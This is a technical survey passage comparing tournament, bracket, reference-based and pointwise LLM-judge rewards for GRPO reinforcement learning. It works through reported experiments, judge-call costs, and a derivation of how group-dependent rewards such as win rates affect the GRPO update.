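In their main results, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate of 41.8% for the seeded bracket on the same benchmark, up from 32.5% in the comparison of schedules. The difference comes from group size, since the main experiment used groups of sixteen and the comparison used groups of eight. The win rate rose with each increase in group size, starting from 20.8% with groups of two. The largest gain from eight to sixteen was on one-day trips, where the win rate went from 34.9% to 58.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger group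 is more likely to contain an excellent trajectory to learn from.

This result is the best argument for partial schedules. A seeded bracket on sixteen rollouts reached 41.8% with 30 comparisons, while a round robin on eight rollouts reached 32.9% with 28. The gap is much larger than the sampling error. The bracket does require generating twice as many rollouts, which can matter more than the judging for an agent that calls search tools at every step. The argument is strongest when judging is the bottleneck.

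The comparison with pointwise training is less controlled. Ordinary GRPO reached 16.4%, and GSPO, a variant that adjusts whole sequences instead of single tokens, reached 17.2%. These runs used the same judge model and criteria, but their judge assessed only the final answers, while the tournament judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. Some of the 25-point lead may come from this extra information.

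On a second benchmark, in which agents research a question online and write a report, the tournament-trained agent won 64.3% of comparisons, compared with 25.2% each for the GRPO and GSPO agents. These win rates count only valid reports, which the tournament-trained agent produced 99% of the time, compared with 32% for the fine-tuned starting model, 17% for the GRPO agent and 21% for the GSPO agent. Most failures occurred because long research overflowed the model's context. Much of the practical gain therefore came from finishing the task more often. On three public writing benchmarks the lead was smaller, with an average score of 80.3 compared with 73.6 for GRPO.

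One of the two evaluating judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge during training, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. The other, Claude 4 Sonnet, was not used in training. Zhang and colleagues checked the evaluations against human judgments and found 73.9% agreement. Outside the benchmarks, they report that a "core business metric", which they do not define, improved from 69% to 80% on complex travel requests from Amap, a Chinese map service.

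### Repeated brackets

Yang and colleagues reduce the luck of the draw by playing the whole bracket several times. In the simplest version of their method, each round shuffles the remaining rollouts and splits them into pairs. The judge picks a winner from each pair using five to seven criteria that GPT-4o wrote for that question. The winner gets one point and advances. After M complete brackets, each rollout has a total of between 0 and 3M points, and the method rescales the totals so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

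$$r_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

Here s_i is the point total of rollout i. (The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.) A rollout that follows the required output format gets an extra 1. If all eight rollouts follow it, the bonus and the rescaling make almost no difference to the advantages. If some do not, the bonus has a large effect, because a rollout that wins the most points but breaks the format gets the same reward as a correctly formatted rollout that wins the fewest.

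Repeating the bracket makes the reward less random. With a perfect judge, the second-best of eight answers wins 1.43 matches per bracket on average, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Averaging three brackets reduces the standard deviation to 0.42. More repeats bring each rollout's total closer to its average over all draws, but that average still favours the winner more strongly than a round robin does.

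Real judges add their own inconsistency, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. After two brackets on a question about research methods, the highest total in the group was three points. Winning a bracket earns three points, so a different rollout must have won each bracket and lost its first match in the other. A judge with a consistent order of preference would have picked the same rollout both times, giving it six points. The inconsistency could come from position bias, near-equal answers or a preference cycle.

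Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model that could search the web and open pages, with groups of eight rollouts. They tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of tasks that call for long research reports. For matches between two answers, the overall scores were:

| Schedule | Judge calls per question | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket (M = 1) | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
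| M = 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| M = 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| M = 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| M = 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Round robin | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |

An epoch is one pass through the training questions. The untrained model scored 32.13.

Yang and colleagues emphasize the result for three brackets (M = 3) after one epoch. This setting used a quarter fewer judge calls than the round robin and scored 6.03 points higher, but after the second epoch its score had fallen by 4.47 points and was below the round robin's. Four brackets used exactly as many judge calls as the round robin and scored about the same after one epoch and 4.47 points higher after two.

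The scores go up, down and up again as M increases, and the pattern changes between epochs. If repetition worked only by making the reward more precise, the scores should rise with M and then level off. Each figure comes from a single training run, so ordinary variation between runs is the simplest explanation. If M made no difference, the five bracket runs would be five samples of the same method, with an average of 47.80 after one epoch and a standard deviation of 3.95. By luck alone, the best of five such runs would on average be about 4.6 points above the mean, and the M = 3 run was 4.5 points above it.

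On the same assumption, the brackets lead the round robin by 1.55 points after one epoch and 1.40 after two, when the standard deviation between runs was 2.93. With only one round-robin run, neither lead is distinguishable from zero. The data suggest that one or two brackets, which use a quarter or half as many judge calls as the round robin, cause no obvious loss. They do not show that brackets train a better model than a round robin, or which M is best.

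Yang and colleagues also tried groups of four answers from which the judge picks two winners, and this version reached the highest score of all after two epochs, 55.09 with M = 8. They suggest instead that matches between two answers work best early in training, when some answers are plainly bad, and that larger groups work better once the answers are closer in quality. But with a single tournament per question, the groups of four were already ahead after the first epoch, by 48.79 to 42.40, and with M = 4, the two-answer matches pulled ahead in the second epoch. Run-to-run variation could account for all of these differences.

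Some of their other results are smoother. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with the groups of four, the first-epoch score rose with each added repeat, from 42.05 for M = 1 to 45.86 for M = 4. By the end of the second epoch, M = 4 had fallen slightly behind, scoring 48.12 against 48.82 for M = 2 and 48.94 for M = 3.

The scores also depend on who grades the reports. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as the judge in training and again on the benchmark, so a model could gain points by learning what this judge likes. To check, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, grade the first-epoch models, using the tournament runs with groups of four:

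| Schedule | Score from the training judge | Score from the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four, M = 1 | 48.79 | 38.64 |
| Groups of four, M = 2 | 49.99 | 42.02 |
| Groups of four, M = 3 | 42.60 | 38.71 |
| Groups of four, M = 4 | 49.90 | 43.06 |
| Round robin | 46.25 | 35.50 |

All four tournament runs beat the round robin under the new judge, which is the best evidence in favour of the method. The gaps between the tournament runs depended on the grader. M = 3 was about 6 points behind M = 1, and also behind the round robin, under the training judge, but it was level with M = 1 under the new judge. Part of the uneven effect of M therefore comes from the grader rather than from training. Both judges belong to the Qwen family, as does the model being trained, so they may share some preferences.

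Repeating this evaluation three times gave nearly the same scores, with standard deviations of at most 0.10, so Yang and colleagues describe the improvements as stable. The repeats show that the judge grades a given model consistently, but they don't measure how much the score would change if the training were run again.

On HealthBench-Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, only one of the four two-answer bracket settings beat the round robin. M = 2 scored 52.54, the round robin scored 51.69, and the lowest bracket setting scored 51.05.

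The savings in time were also smaller than the savings in judge calls. A single bracket makes a quarter of the round robin's calls, but training took 59.7 hours with it and 88.6 hours with the round robin. Four brackets make as many calls as the round robin and took 73.1 hours, so judge calls account for only part of the time. Brackets have the disadvantage that their rounds must run one after another, while a round robin can judge all 28 pairs at once.

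### Tournaments only for tied groups

Another way to save comparisons is to hold fewer tournaments. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, the checker gives them the same reward and every advantage is zero. The usual practice is to discard such groups and generate more. *Reasoning Arena* holds tournaments only for these groups and uses the checker to score the others.

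A partial schedule can also choose opponents while solutions are still arriving, so the judge can start before the slowest one is complete. In one such schedule, each new solution plays the best, median and worst of those already finished. In a group of eight, the first solution has no opponent, the second has one, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each, for a total of at most 18 comparisons.

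With this schedule, win rates would be misleading, because some solutions face harder opponents than others. A solution that only ever played the weakest of the group could have a win rate of 100%, while one that beat the median and the worst but lost to the best would have 67%. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each solution a strength β and sets the probability that i beats j at

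$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The fit finds the strengths that best explain the verdicts, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming extreme when there are few matches. The rewards are these strengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The experiment trained Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B and tested it on four sets of competition mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions and one set of programming tasks. The judge-call counts are averages over all groups, including those that needed no tournament.

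| Reward | Groups sent to the judge | Judge calls per group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 0% | 0 | 46.3% |
| Round robin for every group | 100% | 28 | 51.6% |
| Checker, with a round robin for tied groups | 45% | 12.5 | 53.5% |
| Checker, with live opponents for tied groups | 43% | 7.7 | 53.9% |

The live schedule thus needed fewer judge calls than a pointwise judge, which would make eight per group to score every solution. Zhou and colleagues label the second row "ArenaRL", but it uses a full round robin on every group, not the seeded bracket of Zhang and colleagues. Its lower accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against brackets, but it is evidence for trusting the checker where the checker can tell solutions apart.

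The last two rows give the evidence on partial schedules. Live opponents did as well as the round robin on average, but results varied by test. The round robin scored about 3 points higher on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 4.4 points lower on the 2026 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, so a few points amount to about one problem. The two runs also turned verdicts into rewards differently; the round robin used plain win rates.

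Because tied groups are no longer wasted, training needed about half as many solutions per step. Each step took 27% less time with live opponents and 41% less with the round robin. The live run was slower than the round robin despite making fewer judge calls, probably because its model wrote longer solutions. Neither figure includes the hardware for the judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters.

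When every solution in a group is wrong, the tournament can only reward the better wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues show a case in which the correct answer is 27. One solution is a guess of 41 with almost no argument, and the other gets 20 by extending a pattern from small cases. The judge, which has the correct answer in its prompt, prefers the second, partly for its attempt at reasoning and partly because 20 is closer to 27. Rewarding the attempt may teach the model something useful, but a wrong answer's closeness to the correct one is poor evidence of good reasoning. A partial schedule has fewer other verdicts to outweigh such a mistake.

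## The case for scoring each answer alone or against a fixed reference

In a bracket or a round robin, an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. A pointwise judge avoids this dependence by scoring each answer alone. A pairwise judge can avoid it by comparing every answer with the same reference, such as an answer that another model wrote before training.

Both methods need only K judge calls per group. The judge can assess each answer as soon as it is finished. The average reward can also rise as the model improves, whereas the average win rate in a group is always one half. These rewards also satisfy the usual guarantee that subtracting a baseline leaves the training objective unchanged. That guarantee can fail when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group.

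Each answer gets one number, so the rewards cannot form a cycle even when the judge's preferences do. Suppose the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If B is the reference, A wins and C loses, so training favours A over C even though the judge prefers C to A. A different reference could give a different order.

Pointwise scores also keep the size of the gaps between answers, at least until GRPO rescales them. This helps only if the scores measure the gaps well. *GOPO* (2026) replaces a reward model's scores with ranks, and a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary GRPO at most stages of training. A reference comparison that records only a win or a loss keeps even less information than a ranking.

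### Picking the best of four answers

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg tested whether a full round robin picks better answers than pointwise scoring does. The judge had to choose the best of four answers to each prompt, and he measured its choices by their recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

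Here Q is the average quality of the chosen answers according to separate reference scores. Recovery is 100% if the judge always finds the best answer and 0% if it does only as well as chance. For example, if four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74. A judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, because it missed the only answer that was much better than the others.

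| Judge | Method | Calls per prompt | Recovery | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | Pointwise | 4 | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| | Full round robin | 6 | 12.3% | 478,549 |
| | Four of the six pairs | 4 | 14.5% | – |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | Pointwise | 4 | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| | Full round robin | 6 | 68.6% | 370,950 |
| | Four of the six pairs | 4 | 73.2% | – |

Pointwise scoring did better with both judges and used at most about half as many tokens. The partial schedule was meant to match the pointwise token budget, but at the round robin's average length per call, four comparisons would use about 60% more tokens than pointwise scoring with GPT-4.1-mini and 37% more with GPT-5.

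The samples are small, and Landesberg gives no margins of error for these results. In his main benchmark of 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval for recovery was about ±2 points. If prompts vary as much here, it would be about ±16 points for 100 prompts and ±25 for 40. The error in the difference between two methods could be smaller, since both used the same prompts. But with both judges, four pairs also did better than all six, which is hard to explain except by chance or by verdicts that made the ranking worse.

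His larger tests favoured comparison. GPT-5 chose the better answer in each of 7,000 matched pairs, either from separate scores or by comparing the two directly. Recovery was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. Scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, so overall recovery is higher than it would be on close calls.

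A test on 3,741 prompts with four answers each gave a similar result. Borda scores from the available comparisons recovered 51.3%, against 20.7% for pointwise scores. Landesberg calls this test exploratory because almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. He concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the task. The small round-robin audit is a reason to test a pairwise judge before using it, but weak evidence that pointwise scoring is generally better.

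All of these tests concern selection and involve no training. Selection depends only on which answer ranks first, while GRPO learns from every reward in the group, including those of the worst answers. The candidates in the main benchmark also came from two models and more than one system prompt, so they probably differed more than samples from a single model would.

A pilot closer to GRPO used four samples from one model for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's pointwise scores recovered only 2.2%, and 69.4% of pairs tied. This suggests that pointwise scoring may be weakest on the similar answers that GRPO produces, but the pilot is too small to give a reliable figure and did not test pairwise judging.

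On the main benchmark, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes this information and leaves only the weaker within-prompt signal.

### Scoring several criteria

A pointwise judge can score an answer on several criteria, such as coverage and use of evidence. The simplest reward adds up these scores before GRPO normalizes the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information. In its example with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one rollout fails both tests, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both.

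GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_m w_m \frac{r_{m,i} - \text{mean}(r_m)}{\text{std}(r_m)}$$

Here r_{m,i} is rollout i's score on criterion m, and w_m is that criterion's weight. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding criteria does not increase the size of the updates. In the example with two tests, passing both now gives twice the advantage of passing one.

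Separate normalization also changes how much each criterion counts. Suppose four reports score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for coverage, and 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80 for citations. If the scores are added before normalization, GRPO ranks the reports by coverage, and the citation scores have almost no effect. GDPO with equal weights gives all four reports an advantage of zero, because the two criteria rank them in opposite orders and the normalized scores cancel. Separate normalization therefore lets a criterion affect the reward even when the reports differ only slightly on it, but it amplifies noise if those differences are random.

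Yang and colleagues compared GDPO with other pointwise rewards in experiments on long research reports. All the methods used the same training judge, which gave one overall score out of 10 in some runs and a separate score on each of five to seven criteria in others. The last column shows the scores that a different judge gave the first-epoch models.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | Other judge, after one epoch |
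|---|---|---|---|
| One score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| One score, no division by the standard deviation | 35.95 | 37.38 | 28.13 |
| Criterion scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| Criterion scores, no division by the standard deviation | 36.97 | 37.51 | 30.02 |
| Criterion scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| Round robin | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |

After two epochs, GDPO was level with the round robin according to the training judge, so in at least one run a pointwise judge trained a model about as well as full comparison. After one epoch, GDPO was behind according to both judges. On the medical benchmark HealthBench-Professional, it scored 48.21, the lowest of the five pointwise methods, against 51.69 for the round robin.

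GRPO with one overall score ended almost exactly where the untrained model began, at 32.13. Yang and colleagues argue that pointwise rewards can saturate because the model learns to satisfy the easy criteria, and its answers then get similar scores. But the fall may be specific to this run. Without division by the standard deviation, the result rose slightly in the second epoch. It also rose from 38.07 to 39.16 when they trained a smaller model with the same kind of score, and from 35.28 to 38.95 when they used a different judge for training.

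GDPO's result also weakens the argument that pointwise scoring needs fewer judge calls. The judge scores one criterion per call, so five to seven criteria require 40 to 56 calls for a group of eight answers, more than the round robin's 28. Yang and colleagues list 8 calls for pointwise scoring, but that figure fits only the runs with one overall score. Training with pointwise scoring was still much faster, averaging 11.5 hours across the five pointwise methods, compared with 88.6 hours for the round robin.

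### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

Human preferences between two answers are cheaper to collect than scores for single answers. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these preferences to train a judge that scores each answer on its own. The comparisons happen before reinforcement learning, and the trained judge needs only one call per answer.

Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM) trains a judge on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The judge sees one answer at a time, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, usually four times per answer. Each score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. For pairs with a strong human preference, the gap must be at least one point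 larger.

Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6.5, and the rejected answer scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4, which average 5.5. The preferred answer's 8, 7 and 6 are above the rejected answer's average, so each gets a reward of 1, while its 5 gets −1. The rejected answer's 6, 5 and 4 are below the preferred answer's average, so each gets 1, while its 7 gets −1. GRPO then normalizes the rewards separately for each answer and trains the judge to produce more critiques and scores like those that got 1.

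Song and colleagues also tried giving the judge more reward for larger gaps between the two answers' scores. Training collapsed because the judge kept widening the gap after it had ranked the answers correctly. The version that compares each score with an average was more stable.

The resulting judge averaged 77.1% accuracy on two judge benchmarks, close to the 77.7% of a pairwise judge built from the same 32-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data. In another comparison, with a smaller model and equal sampling budgets during training, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points. IRPM gave tied scores to 8.2% of pairs across its benchmarks, but averaging eight scores per answer cut this to 0.47% and raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%.

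Song and colleagues then used their judge, IRPM, to train Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. That judge needs 32 comparisons for a group of eight answers, while IRPM needs eight scores. With four IRPM scores averaged per answer, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

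Time savings were smaller than the difference in calls suggests. Training the IRPM judge took 82 hours, against 60 for RM-R1, but the reinforcement learning that followed took 47 hours instead of 108. The total fell from 168 hours to 129, and reusing the judge would save more. These results support pointwise judging for questions with definite answers, but they do not show how well IRPM would train a model to write essays or plan trips.

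### When the model outgrows its reference

Scoring against a fixed reference keeps a direct comparison, which pointwise scoring lacks. The main objection is saturation. As the model improves, its answers may beat the reference almost every time. If all K answers win, they receive the same reward and every advantage is zero.

If each answer beats the reference independently with probability p, the probability that a group gives no signal is

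$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

The second term covers groups in which every answer loses. For a group of eight with firm verdicts and no ties:

| Chance of beating the reference | Groups with no signal | Average judge calls per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1 |
| 80% | 16.8% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 14.0 |
| 95% | 66.3% | 23.8 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 103.6 |

At 95%, a trainer who discards groups without a signal must generate about three groups, or 24 answers, to get one useful group. Judging them takes almost as many calls as a round robin on eight answers, which takes 28. A round robin avoids this saturation because the opponents improve along with the model.

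The problem is worse if some prompts are easier than others. Suppose the model beats the reference 90% of the time on half the prompts and 100% of the time on the other half. Its average win rate is still 95%, but 72% of groups now contain no loss. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics training with right-or-wrong rewards, where groups with identical rewards were more common than the average success rate would suggest.

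The remaining signal may also be unreliable. In a group with seven wins and one loss, GRPO gives the losing answer an advantage of −2.65 and each winner 0.38. If the judge is wrong in 5% of its verdicts, a model that always writes the better answer will still appear to lose 5% of the time, and training would push hardest against answers that lost only because the judge was wrong.

Using win probabilities instead of firm verdicts can preserve differences among the winners. To get these probabilities, a trainer must either collect repeated votes, which adds judge calls, or rely on the judge's own estimate. If most answers have win probabilities close to 1, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small errors in those estimates.

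Another reply is to use a stronger reference, which requires a better answer for each training prompt, from a person or a more capable model. A stronger reference can also cause the opposite problem early in training. A model that beats it only 5% of the time loses every comparison in 66% of groups of eight. Starting with a weaker reference and adding a stronger one later avoids this, but comparing every answer with both doubles the judge calls per group from 8 to 16.

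A trainer can instead refresh the reference, replacing it with a recent answer from the model whenever the win rate gets too high. This requires a rule for when to refresh and at least one new answer per prompt each time. Refreshing also changes what the reward means. If the win rate falls from 90% to 50% after a refresh, the only cause may be the stronger opponent, so measuring progress requires another reference that stays fixed.

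Refreshing the reference often keeps it close to the current model, as with the greedy anchor that Zhang and colleagues use. The reward then measures roughly what a round-robin win rate does, but with one opponent instead of seven. Song and colleagues point out that no one has explicitly measured the performance lost by relying on a single sampled reference, as *Writing-Zero* does.

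## Whether dependence on the rest of the group changes the objective

In a group of four that the judge ranks A, B, C, D, answer B beats two of its three groupmates. Its win rate is 2/3 and its advantage is 0.45, so training makes B more likely. If the model had sampled an answer E that beats B instead of sampling D, B would have beaten only C. Its win rate would have been 1/3 and its advantage −0.45, so training would have made the same answer less likely.

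GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so advantages always depend on the group. A pointwise judge gives an answer B the same reward whatever else the model samples, while B's win rate depends on the other answers. Much of this variation is noise that averages out over many groups. But B also lowers the win rate of every answer that loses to it, and GRPO subtracts the group's average win rate from B's own. This effect is present in every group that contains B, so more data would not remove it. If it biases the update, GRPO is optimizing something other than the average reward.

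### Own value and externality

Subtracting the group mean is normally safe because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Let s(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction to move the model's parameters to make answer y more likely. Because the probabilities have a fixed sum, s(y) averages to zero over answers sampled from the model. Subtracting a number from y's reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the number doesn't depend on y. The rewards of y's groupmates don't depend on y if a pointwise judge sets them, but they generally do if the judge compares the groupmates with y.

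Gao and colleagues work out what GRPO optimizes when they fail it. They assume that the model samples the K answers independently, that the reward treats an answer's groupmates alike, and that GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Their result uses two quantities for each answer:

$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{K} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y]$$

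The own value is y's average reward over all the groups it might appear in. The externality is the average total reward of its K − 1 groupmates in those groups. If J is the expected average reward of a group, then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\, s(y)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{GRPO update}] = (K-1)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{\text{ext}(y)}{K-1}\Big)\, s(y)\Big]$$

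To raise the group's average reward, training has to give an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards a weight of 1. GRPO gives that effect a weight of −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for K = 2, −1/3 for K = 4 and −1/7 for K = 8.

The proof is short. The GRPO update adds up (r_k − r̄) s(y_k) over the group, where r̄ is the group mean. Because r̄ includes r_k itself,

$$r_k - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j\Big)$$

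If we hold y_k fixed and average over everything else, the term r_k becomes own(y_k) and the sum over the groupmates becomes ext(y_k). Adding up K such terms gives the second formula. The first formula holds because a change in the model affects all K answers, and each answer can change every reward in the group. The gradient of J therefore multiplies s(y_k) by the group's total reward, whose average for a given y_k is own(y_k) + ext(y_k).

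With a pointwise reward, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, so the two formulas give the same direction. With a group-dependent reward, GRPO scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers in its group. These differences sum to zero, which is why Gao and colleagues describe the process as a tournament.

Tournament rewards are unsuitable when an answer's value lies in what it adds to the group. If the reward includes a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group, then with K = 2 both answers get the same bonus, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Two different good answers therefore get the same advantages as two copies of one good answer. The bonus keeps a third of its weight in ∇J with K = 4, and three sevenths with K = 8.

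Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its contribution to the group's total reward:

$$A_k = R(\text{group}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\, R(\text{group without } y_k)$$

Here R is the total reward of a set of answers, calculated as if that set were the whole group. The second term doesn't depend on y_k, so the average update follows ∇J.

In the main test of Team-GRPO, a nine-billion-parameter model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country. The reward favoured answers that were common in that country and penalized repeating a groupmate's answer, so that the model would reproduce the whole spread of opinion. With groups of two (K = 2), GRPO cancelled the penalty and pushed the model towards the majority answer. The model's squared error against the real distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49 under GRPO and fell to 0.08 under Team-GRPO.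 Larger groups helped GRPO, but its error was still 0.18 at both K = 4 and K = 8. In a separate test on open-ended requests with K = 2, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56.

None of these runs trained on win rates. Gao and colleagues checked their formulas for rewards with a fixed total only by computing the expected updates exactly for small sets of possible answers.

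### What the identity implies for win rates

Win rates are a special case because they always average one half, so the rewards in a group add up to K/2. An answer can gain only what its groupmates lose:

$$\text{ext}(y) = \frac{K}{2} - \text{own}(y)$$

Substituting this into the GRPO formula gives

$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\Big(\frac{K}{2} - \text{own}(y)\Big) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant}$$

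The constant drops out, and the factor K/(K − 1) only makes the steps larger. GRPO therefore moves the model in the direction set by own(y), the same direction a trainer would get by ignoring externalities. More simply, the group mean is always 1/2, so GRPO subtracts a constant, which cannot bias the update.

When the reward is a win rate, own(y) is p(y), the probability that y beats a random answer from the current model. The expected advantage of y is p(y) − 1/2, so training makes answers more likely if they would beat the model's answers more than half the time and less likely if they would win less often than that.

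The gradient of J, by contrast, is zero, because no change to the model can raise the average win rate. Team-GRPO, which follows this gradient, would learn nothing. The total reward of the full group is K/2, and that of the group without y_k is (K − 1)/2, so

$$A_k = \frac{K}{2} - \frac{K}{K-1} \cdot \frac{K-1}{2} = 0$$

for every answer in every group of three or more. The correction that rescues a diversity bonus would switch off training on win rates.

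What GRPO improves at each step is the chance of beating the model as it was before that step. As the model changes, so does the standard. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the judge always ranks X, Y, Z, and that identical answers tie:

| Model's probabilities for X, Y, Z | p(X) | p(Y) | p(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
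| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Early in training, Y is better than most of what the model writes, and its expected advantage is 0.25. Once X is common, Y loses more often than it wins, and its expected advantage is −0.15. The reward for X falls from 0.95 to 0.60, although X remains the best answer. The rewards in each row average 0.5 when weighted by the model's probabilities.

Gao and colleagues also show that such an update is in general not the gradient of any fixed objective, which matters most when the judge's preferences are cyclic.

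### Mixing win rates with other rewards

In their review of published methods, Gao and colleagues describe the win rates that Wang and colleagues use as "harmless alone". The qualification matters because many trainers add another reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting or a penalty for length. Let the total reward be f(y) plus the win rate, where f is a pointwise term. The expected GRPO update then follows

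$$f(y) + \frac{K}{K-1}\, p(y)$$

so the win rate counts for more than the reward formula intends. The distortion comes from f. The group mean of f includes the answer's own f, so subtracting it removes 1/K of the signal. The mean of the win rates is a constant and removes nothing.

The extra weight can change which of two drafts GRPO training favours when their rewards are close. Suppose the longer draft has a win probability 0.25 higher than the shorter one, but a length penalty 0.27 larger. The reward formula favours the shorter draft by 0.02. In groups of eight, the extra weight raises the 0.25 gain to 0.286, so training favours the longer draft. In groups of sixteen, it raises the gain only to 0.267, so training still favours the shorter one.

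A pairwise diversity bonus has the opposite problem. The table compares how much each kind of reward counts in the update, with the pointwise reward set to 1.

| What the update follows | Pointwise reward | Win rate | Pairwise diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's own reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
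| The group's average reward (Team-GRPO) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding a diversity bonus to win rates produces half the intended amount of diversity relative to the judge's preferences in groups of four, and has no effect in groups of two.

For a pointwise term in groups of eight, the error is only 14%. A trainer who chooses the weights by trial and error has probably compensated for it without noticing, but the weights will need adjusting if the group size changes. The exact remedy is to subtract 1/2 from each win rate, and to subtract the mean of the other K − 1 answers' pointwise rewards from each pointwise reward. Gao and colleagues generalize this to any group-dependent reward by recalculating the other answers' rewards as if the answer being scored had never been in the group. For win rates, this means deleting that answer's row and column from the win matrix, which needs no further judge calls.

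Team-GRPO is a poor remedy here because it gives the win rate no weight. If the two rewards were format and win rate, it would train the model on format alone.

### Which rewards have a constant total

The argument for win rates depends on the constant total, and some ways of scoring the judge's verdicts don't have one. For a group of eight:

| Reward | Total for the group | Constant? |
|---|---|---|
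| Win rate, with half a win for a tie | 4 | Yes |
| Untied ranks, in equal steps from 1 to 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Wins in a knockout bracket | 7 | Yes |
| Wins in three Swiss rounds | 12 | Yes |
| Wins in double elimination | 14 or 15 | No |
| Win rate, with nothing for a tie | 4, minus 1/7 for each tied pair | No |
| Points from several brackets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Varies with the spread of points | No |

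The total number of wins in a bracket is constant because every match has one winner. With a random draw, GRPO therefore follows each answer's own value here too. That value is the expected number of matches won, which separates the best answer from the rest more sharply than a win rate does.

The ranks that Zhang and colleagues assign also have a constant total, but their group includes one greedily decoded answer, and the identity covers only random samples. Subtracting a constant is still harmless for the sampled answers. If training also updates on the greedy answer, it makes that answer more likely whenever its average rank is above the middle of the group, even if the answer is no better than the samples ranked beside it.

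If a tie earns nothing, the total is no longer constant, because both answers in the pair lose the half win they would otherwise get. The two answers share this penalty, so under GRPO it acts like a diversity bonus and gets less weight than the rest of the win rate. The penalty has half its intended strength in groups of four and no effect in groups of two, where both answers get zero. This lower weight reduces the unfairness to answers that the judge cannot separate, but does not remove it in larger groups.

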